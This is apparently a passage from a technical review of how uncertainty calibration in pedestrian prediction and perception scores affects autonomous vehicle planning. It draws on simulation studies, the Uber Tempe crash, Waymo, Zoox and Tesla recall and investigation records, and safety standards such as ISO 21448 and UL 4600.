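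F_observed(c) is the share of true positions whose squared error, divided by the stated covariance as in NEES, is at most c. For a correct two-dimensional Gaussian, this share is F(c) = 1 − exp(−c/2), which gives 39% at c = 1 and 86% at c = 4. The constant β sets the weight of the calibration term. The second term is needed because a predictor could satisfy the calibration term with large position errors if it also stated large covariances.

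Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues retrained four network designs on four sets of pedestrian recordings and gave the forecasts to a planner for a simulated robot. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the share of true positions that the predicted regions were supposed to contain and the share they did contain. Each cell shows this error with the usual loss, then with the new one.

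| Network and recordings | Calibration error | Position error | Success rate | Path length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social-STGCNN, UNIV | 0.132 → 0.056 | 0.72 → 0.66 m | 0.71 → 0.85 | 28.1 → 28.5 m |
| DSTIGCN, ETH | 0.157 → 0.060 | 1.14 → 3.25 m | 0.80 → 0.91 | 15.8 → 20.6 m |
| SLSTM, ETH | 0.091 → 0.088 | 2.26 → 1.58 m | 0.86 → 0.82 | 20.2 → 20.9 m |
| Social-STGCNN, ETH | 0.107 → 0.162 | 4.08 → 2.37 m | 0.95 → 0.93 | 22.8 → 19.9 m |

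For Social-STGCNN on UNIV, the region that should contain 86% of true positions contained only 58% with the usual loss and 76% with the new one. With the new loss, the robot also spent 8% of its time within 0.6 m of a pedestrian, down from 15%.

Calibration improved in 15 of the 16 combinations of network and recordings. Success rose in ten, fell in five and stayed the same in one, with an average gain of about 3 percentage points. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues observe that small improvements in calibration did not help planning, which is consistent with the result for SLSTM on ETH. Most of the gains are small in absolute terms. UNIV has 52 scenarios, so the largest gain there is about seven more successes, and SLSTM on ETH had about two fewer successes in 44 scenarios. The scenarios aren't independent, because each recorded clip provides four of them and neighbouring clips overlap.

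The robot's route became longer in 15 of the 16 combinations. Longer routes are reasonable if the old forecasts were overconfident. But any change that made the robot more cautious might also have helped. A fair comparison would include the old forecasts with all covariances enlarged by one factor, chosen to make the routes as long as those from the new forecasts.

The second term of the loss also changes the predicted positions, so a higher success rate could come from better positions or better covariances. DSTIGCN on ETH is the best evidence for the covariances, since its success rate rose although its position error almost tripled. But Social-STGCNN, trained in the usual way, had the largest position error of all, 4.08 m, and the highest success rate on ETH. Either the ETH scenarios depend little on good forecasts, or the covariances made up for the bad positions. The researchers also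 retuned the training settings for the new loss but kept the published settings for the old one.

Better calibration did not fully carry over to unseen scenes. When Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues trained DSTIGCN on three of the four datasets and tested it on the fourth, the average calibration error with the new loss rose from 0.056 to 0.152. That was still lower than the 0.196 with the usual loss, but on ZARA the new loss did worse, at 0.144 compared with 0.103. The researchers did not repeat the planning experiments with these forecasts.

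The results also may not apply to a planner with a different rule for avoiding collisions. This planner limits the collision probability to 20%, and approximates that probability by multiplying the predicted density at the robot's position by the collision area. For a forecast with equal uncertainty in both directions, this product can't exceed 20% once the standard deviation is above 0.63 m. The limit then no longer restricts the robot, which is the dilution described earlier. The planner also keeps a fixed minimum distance and applies a penalty that increases with the covariance, so wider forecasts can still produce longer detours.

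Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues prefer calibration during training because fitting a correction afterwards requires extra data and, in their view, doesn't improve the predicted regions. They don't compare the two approaches. In *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion*, Xue, Kam and colleagues (2026) used held-out data to fit a covariance scaling factor for each time step of the forecast. The negative log-likelihood improved in all four test settings, by 0.1 to 10.9, although with large variation within each setting. A simple correction can therefore improve a distribution without retraining the predictor.

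### Isolating the cause

If two sets of simulated runs differ in a single input, that input caused any systematic difference in the results, at least within the simulator. Shah and colleagues met this condition by scaling the covariance and keeping the predicted position, so their experiment is the best designed of the three for showing cause, although its results are noisy. Retraining a network changes too many things at once to isolate a cause, and changing a localization program's noise settings may do the same.

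Changing only the prediction setting in the densest corridor also gives a fairly clean comparison. Underconfident prediction raised the success rate by 8 percentage points with overconfident localization and by 20 points with underconfident localization. The stated uncertainty about pedestrians therefore probably affected whether the robot reached its goal in this crowd.

A better experiment would run one predictor on the same scenarios with its raw covariances, with covariances corrected on held-out data, and with covariances that are too large or too small by known factors. Comparing the results scenario by scenario would remove much of the noise.

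Multiplying every covariance by the same factor only crudely imitates real errors, which include rare but very large errors, errors that repeat from frame to frame, and missed people. In these three studies, no detection network supplied a class or existence score to the planner. The studies test wrong position uncertainty, so their success rates can't be used to estimate the harm from an inflated pedestrian score.

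### Simulated people and drivers

The way other road users are simulated can affect a planner's results as much as the covariances do. The usual reactive vehicles in nuPlan follow a simple distance-keeping rule and don't change lanes to avoid a conflict. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced them with vehicles whose behavior was learned from data. On its hard test set, the rule-based planner PDM-Closed fell from 75.2 to 67.3 points out of 100, while the learned Diffusion-Planner rose from 68.8 to 75.7, which reversed their order. Both changes are larger than the gain Shah and colleagues got from scaling HAICU's covariances.

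Simulated pedestrians may get out of the way too readily. In *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, Trautman and Patel (2020) report that one of their planners had no collisions in a crowd simulator but was unsafe in 17% of runs on recorded crowds, which they attribute to overly flexible simulated humans. An overconfident planner would have fewer collisions in such a simulator because the pedestrians would compensate for its mistakes.

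Recorded pedestrians have the opposite fault, because they keep to their original paths even if a robot is in the way. *CaRL* notes that, similarly, a vehicle in replayed traffic can end up in a collision just by standing still. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues use recorded crowds, so some collisions in their scenarios might not have happened if the pedestrians could have stepped aside. This may favour forecasts that make the robot take wide detours. Running the same planner with both kinds of pedestrian would show how much its success depends on whether pedestrians give way.

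## Evidence from vehicles in service and the demands of safety standards

Simulations can isolate the effect of a wrong covariance, but only records of real vehicles can show whether wrong scores have caused crashes. None of the accident and recall documents discussed here establishes that miscalibration caused a crash, but several describe a vehicle acting on a wrong label, score or prediction.

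### Tempe, 2018

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed how the vehicle's software had labelled her:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
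| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the vehicle's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the vehicle's lane |

Each time the label changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions when predicting its path. It also treated any object labeled "other" as stationary. It therefore never predicted that the pedestrian would keep walking across the road, although it tracked her until the crash.

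The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. The vehicle was travelling at about 45 mph and needed about 42 metres to stop within Uber's limits on how hard and how abruptly it could brake. At that speed, it covered 42 metres in 2.1 seconds. Uber had also programmed it to delay emergency braking by one second, and not to brake hard if doing so could no longer prevent the collision.

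The timeline lists only labels, without their scores, so it doesn't show whether the classifier was overconfident. A well calibrated classifier could have produced the same sequence if its scores were about 0.35 for vehicle, 0.33 for bicycle and 0.32 for other, because tiny changes would keep switching the top label. The fault would then lie in predicting a path from the top label alone, which treats a score of 0.35 as if it were 1. Temperature scaling would not have helped, because it never changes the top label.

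The braking delay suggests that Uber distrusted the software's detections rather than placing too much confidence in them. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres.

NTSB is also not quite clear about why the software never labelled the woman a pedestrian. In one passage, it attributes this to her crossing away from a crosswalk. In another, it says the software could identify pedestrians but did not assume they might cross there. If her location affected the label, something like a wrong prior may have contributed. Otherwise, the assumption about crosswalks affected only her predicted path.

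After the crash, Uber changed its software so that it kept an object's position history when the object's label changed, allowed for people crossing midblock and no longer delayed braking. In Uber's own simulation, later software identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. The simulation tested all the changes together, so it can't show which mattered.

Other safeguards might have prevented the death without any change to the scores. Uber had switched off Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. Volvo simulated its system's response to 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. The system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The NTSB also concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

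### A score for damage

In May 2024, a Waymo vehicle without passengers hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in an alley in Phoenix. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which the company filed with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, lists four conditions that together could lead to such a collision:

- The pole stood within the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the driveable surface.
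- The perception system gave the pole "a low damage score".
- The pole was in the vehicle's intended path.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the vehicle would avoid.

This is the clearest public example of a perception score affecting how a vehicle moved. Waymo did not define the score or explain how the planner used it. The name suggests an estimate of how much harm a collision with the object would cause rather than the probability that the object exists.

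In the earlier braking rule, p > B/C, such an estimate belongs in C, the harm from a collision. If the software rates a pole as no worse to hit than a plastic bag, C can be smaller than B. The vehicle then won't brake even if p, the probability that the pole is there, is 1, so calibrating the pole's existence score wouldn't help. But if Waymo computes the damage score from class probabilities, such as the probability that an object is solid, miscalibration could have contributed.

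Waymo gave no cause in the report, and it corrected the software and the map on all 672 vehicles. *The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024), a post on safety researcher Philip Koopman's blog, asks how reviews, simulation and road tests missed the low damage scores for poles. It suggests that the vehicle could probably drive down the middle of the alley without trouble and failed only when it pulled over. A test covering every pole a vehicle passes could miss such an error, because few poles stand where the vehicle would pull over.

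### An "inaccurately confident prediction"

Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) is the record that comes closest to naming overconfidence. In April 2025, an unoccupied Zoox robotaxi collided with a car in Las Vegas. Zoox wrote that when a car creeps out of a driveway and then stops, its robotaxis "may make an inaccurately confident prediction" that the car will continue into their lane. The robotaxis may then plan a path around that prediction and be unable to respond in time.

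The report shows that the prediction was wrong and that the planner relied on it, but not that the predictor was miscalibrated, because Zoox described only cars that stopped. Suppose the predictor gives each of 100 creeping cars a 0.9 probability of continuing, and 90 of them continue. The predictor is perfectly calibrated on these cars, even though it gave the ten that stopped a 0.9 probability of continuing. Testing its calibration would also require data on the 90 that continued.

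Zoox found that the problem occurred only above 40 mph. Either the predictions were worse at those speeds, or they were equally bad at lower speeds but the vehicle had time to correct its path. The two cases would need different remedies, and Zoox did not say which one applied. It also did not publish any probabilities or describe how the software update changed them.

The case also shows that overestimating a danger can be unsafe. If the system wrongly predicts that a car will enter the lane, a path chosen to avoid the car's predicted position could lead towards where it actually stops.

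### Changed predictions and missed hazards

A Waymo recall over school buses shows how changing one module can disrupt another. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's vehicles had long had a feature to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. The software then treated some vehicles that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

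Waymo reported only that the new method changed how the existing feature behaved, so the method may have been more accurate on average. Waymo did not mention scores, but the failure resembles the earlier case of a retrained detector whose scores no longer suit a tracker's old threshold.

Waymo's explanation may also be incomplete. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, NHTSA opened a further inquiry because most of the incidents occurred after the date of the remedy. The NTSB is separately investigating incidents with school buses in Austin, Texas, and has not yet determined a probable cause.

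In other cases, the hazard was missing from the vehicle's picture of the scene, or the vehicle detected it and responded too weakly:

- Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) concerns stopped vehicles that might move off after losing track of a person lying beside them, which leaves no score to recalibrate.
- Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns vehicles on faster roads that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane and slowed down but did not stop. A low detection score is one possible reason, and a planning rule that asked only for slowing is another.
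- Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns vehicles that drove into motorway construction zones because they gave priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognize the zone. That wording leaves open whether perception or planning was at fault.

Part of the remedy for the construction zones was to make the vehicle slow down whenever its software detects that it may be in one. This is a sensible use of an uncertain detection, because slowing down usually does little harm.

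Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a camera-only driver assistance system, has a separate program to detect when the cameras' visibility is poor. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect the poor visibility or did not warn the driver until immediately before the collision. Tesla estimated that a later update to the program might have affected three of the nine crashes.

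In July 2026, as part of a continuing investigation, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla how the system identifies obscured vision, giving "confidence scores" and sensor monitoring as examples. The request contains no finding that Tesla misused a score. NHTSA also requested detection and classification distances and the accuracy of speed measurements in fog, smoke and glare. These figures would show how well the system sees in those conditions, but not how often a detection with a confidence of 0.9 is right.

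### Why public records rarely isolate a score

Calibration is measured over many cases, so a single accident report cannot show whether a score was well calibrated. Investigators would also need data on similar cases that ended without a collision, and those cases usually go unreported.

The recall form has fields for the defect, its cause and the remedy, but none for calibration data. Waymo left the cause blank or marked it as not reported in its recalls for the pole, the school buses and the construction zones. Companies also have good reason to fix everything they can at once, which makes it harder to learn afterwards which fault mattered. NHTSA believes that crashes may have been under-reported because of limitations in Tesla's data and labelling.

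A company could learn much more from its own recordings. It could replay a crash in simulation with the original score and then with a corrected one, changing nothing else. If the vehicle brakes in time only with the corrected score, the original score helped cause the crash. To find out whether the score was miscalibrated, the company would also have to compare the scores in all similar cases with the outcomes.

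### Learned interfaces

Some developers try to avoid the problem by training perception, prediction and planning as a single network. In October 2025, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, argued that the interfaces between these modules are hard to define. He described a network that turns camera images directly into driving commands and said it can also output results that people can interpret, such as which space is occupied.

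In December 2025, Waymo described a design whose components exchange learned lists of numbers and can be trained together, but also output explicit objects and road features that help check the vehicle's plans. The recall reports are consistent with this kind of design because both Waymo and Zoox refer to predictions that influence a later decision, but neither company disclosed whether those predictions are probabilities.

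The argument for a learned interface is strongest in a case like Tempe, where the software reduced an ambiguous object to one label and discarded its tracking history whenever the label changed. A jointly trained network could pass on the object's shape, its motion and the uncertainty about its class without anyone defining a score. Training on driving outcomes would also reward the network for keeping information that improves the plan.

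But joint training doesn't guarantee correct uncertainty. If the network uses a softmax to choose between possible paths and is trained with log loss, its scores can be inflated, just as an image classifier's can. It can also be wrong in fog if its training data contained little fog.

A learned interface is also harder to inspect. Engineers can check a pedestrian score against how often a pedestrian was present, but they can't do this for a list of 256 numbers with no stated meaning. They can train an extra output to estimate the probability of a pedestrian from the list. Even if this estimate is well calibrated, the planner may rely on other information in the list. To test whether the planner uses the information about the pedestrian, engineers would have to alter that information and see whether the plan changes.

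Learned interfaces probably reduce the loss of information between modules, but they don't remove the need for calibration. If the network outputs a collision risk for the planned motion, a team can test calibration by comparing that risk with what happens. Because collisions are so rare, this test needs far more driving than a check of pedestrian scores.

### What the standards require

Three documents are particularly relevant to uncertain outputs. None of them sets a general numerical limit for calibration error.

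ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise even though no part has broken. Developers following it look for weaknesses in the system's design or performance, and for the conditions that expose them. For example, a detector's overconfident scores are a weakness that fog can expose. Developers also have to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, including the risk from situations they haven't thought of.

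ISO/PAS 8800:2024, which is specific to AI in road vehicles, requires developers to derive safety requirements for an AI component from the vehicle's needs, manage the data used for training and testing, and keep monitoring the component in use. If a fusion filter treats a score as a probability, calibration should therefore be one of the component's requirements, though the developers still have to decide how much calibration error to allow.

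UL 4600 requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an automated vehicle is acceptably safe. It also requires safety performance indicators, measurements that show when a claim in the safety case no longer holds. For example, a claim could be that at most 5% of objects with a given low pedestrian score are pedestrians, and the indicator would be the percentage measured in service.

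A vehicle can be on the road without meeting any of these standards. NTSB noted in its Tempe report that NHTSA had set no mandatory safety standards for automated driving systems. NHTSA's voluntary guidance listed 12 safety elements, including object detection, validation and data recording, but had little detail on how developers could achieve them.

### A record of assumptions for a score

A failure analysis can make the assumptions about a score explicit. The example below uses the half-hidden woman from the first section. The planner brakes when the collision risk exceeds 1%, and a pedestrian in that spot steps out one time in five, so the vehicle should brake at any score above 0.05.

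| Item | Example entry |
| --- | --- |
| Event | A person is within 1 m of the stated position |
| Population | Possible pedestrians within 50 m on city streets, with separate results for day, night and half-hidden people |
| Tolerated error | In any narrow range of scores below 0.05, at most 5% are people |
| Dependence over time | A track never counts as more than two independent readings |
| Check in use | Compare early scores with what the vehicle finds at close range |

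The event entry would prevent anyone from using a damage score or a box-quality score as an existence probability. The population entry should also give the software version and list every component that uses the score, so a team that changes the network knows which components to retest, including old features like the one in the school bus recall.

The tolerated error has to be based on the decision rather than on an overall ECE limit. For this planner, a score of 0.04 when the real frequency is 0.07 prevents braking, while an error of the same size near 0.60 does not change its action. If 4% of the cases are really people, a team needs more than 1,000 independent cases to show with 95% confidence that the share is below 5%.

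The limit of two independent readings would be right for long tracks if the evidence in every pair of frames had a correlation of 0.5, as in the earlier tempering example. A team should measure this correlation on its own recordings. Errors can also repeat across a fleet. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo vehicles drove between cones into closed motorway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The vehicles all used the same automated driving system, so counting seven independent failures would overstate how much evidence they provide about the system's general error rate.

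Objects become easier to recognize as a vehicle approaches, so a vehicle in service can check its early scores against its later identifications. If it gives 1,000 distant objects a score of 0.02 for being a person and later identifies 100 of them as people, the early scores were far too low. This check misses anyone the vehicle never detects, and it can miss mistakes that the detector still makes at close range. Human-labelled samples or checks with a different sensor would catch some of those cases.

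The record should also state how quickly the check must work and what the vehicle does when the check fails. A warning just before impact, as in the Tesla crashes, comes too late for a driver to act. Comparing scores over weeks can show that a detector needs recalibrating, but a vehicle approaching a fog bank needs a fast check of its sensors and a response such as slowing down.

Finally, the vehicle should log the raw score, the corrected score, the value that the planner used and the software version. It should log these on ordinary drives as well as in crashes, because ordinary drives supply the cases in which the same score led to no harm.
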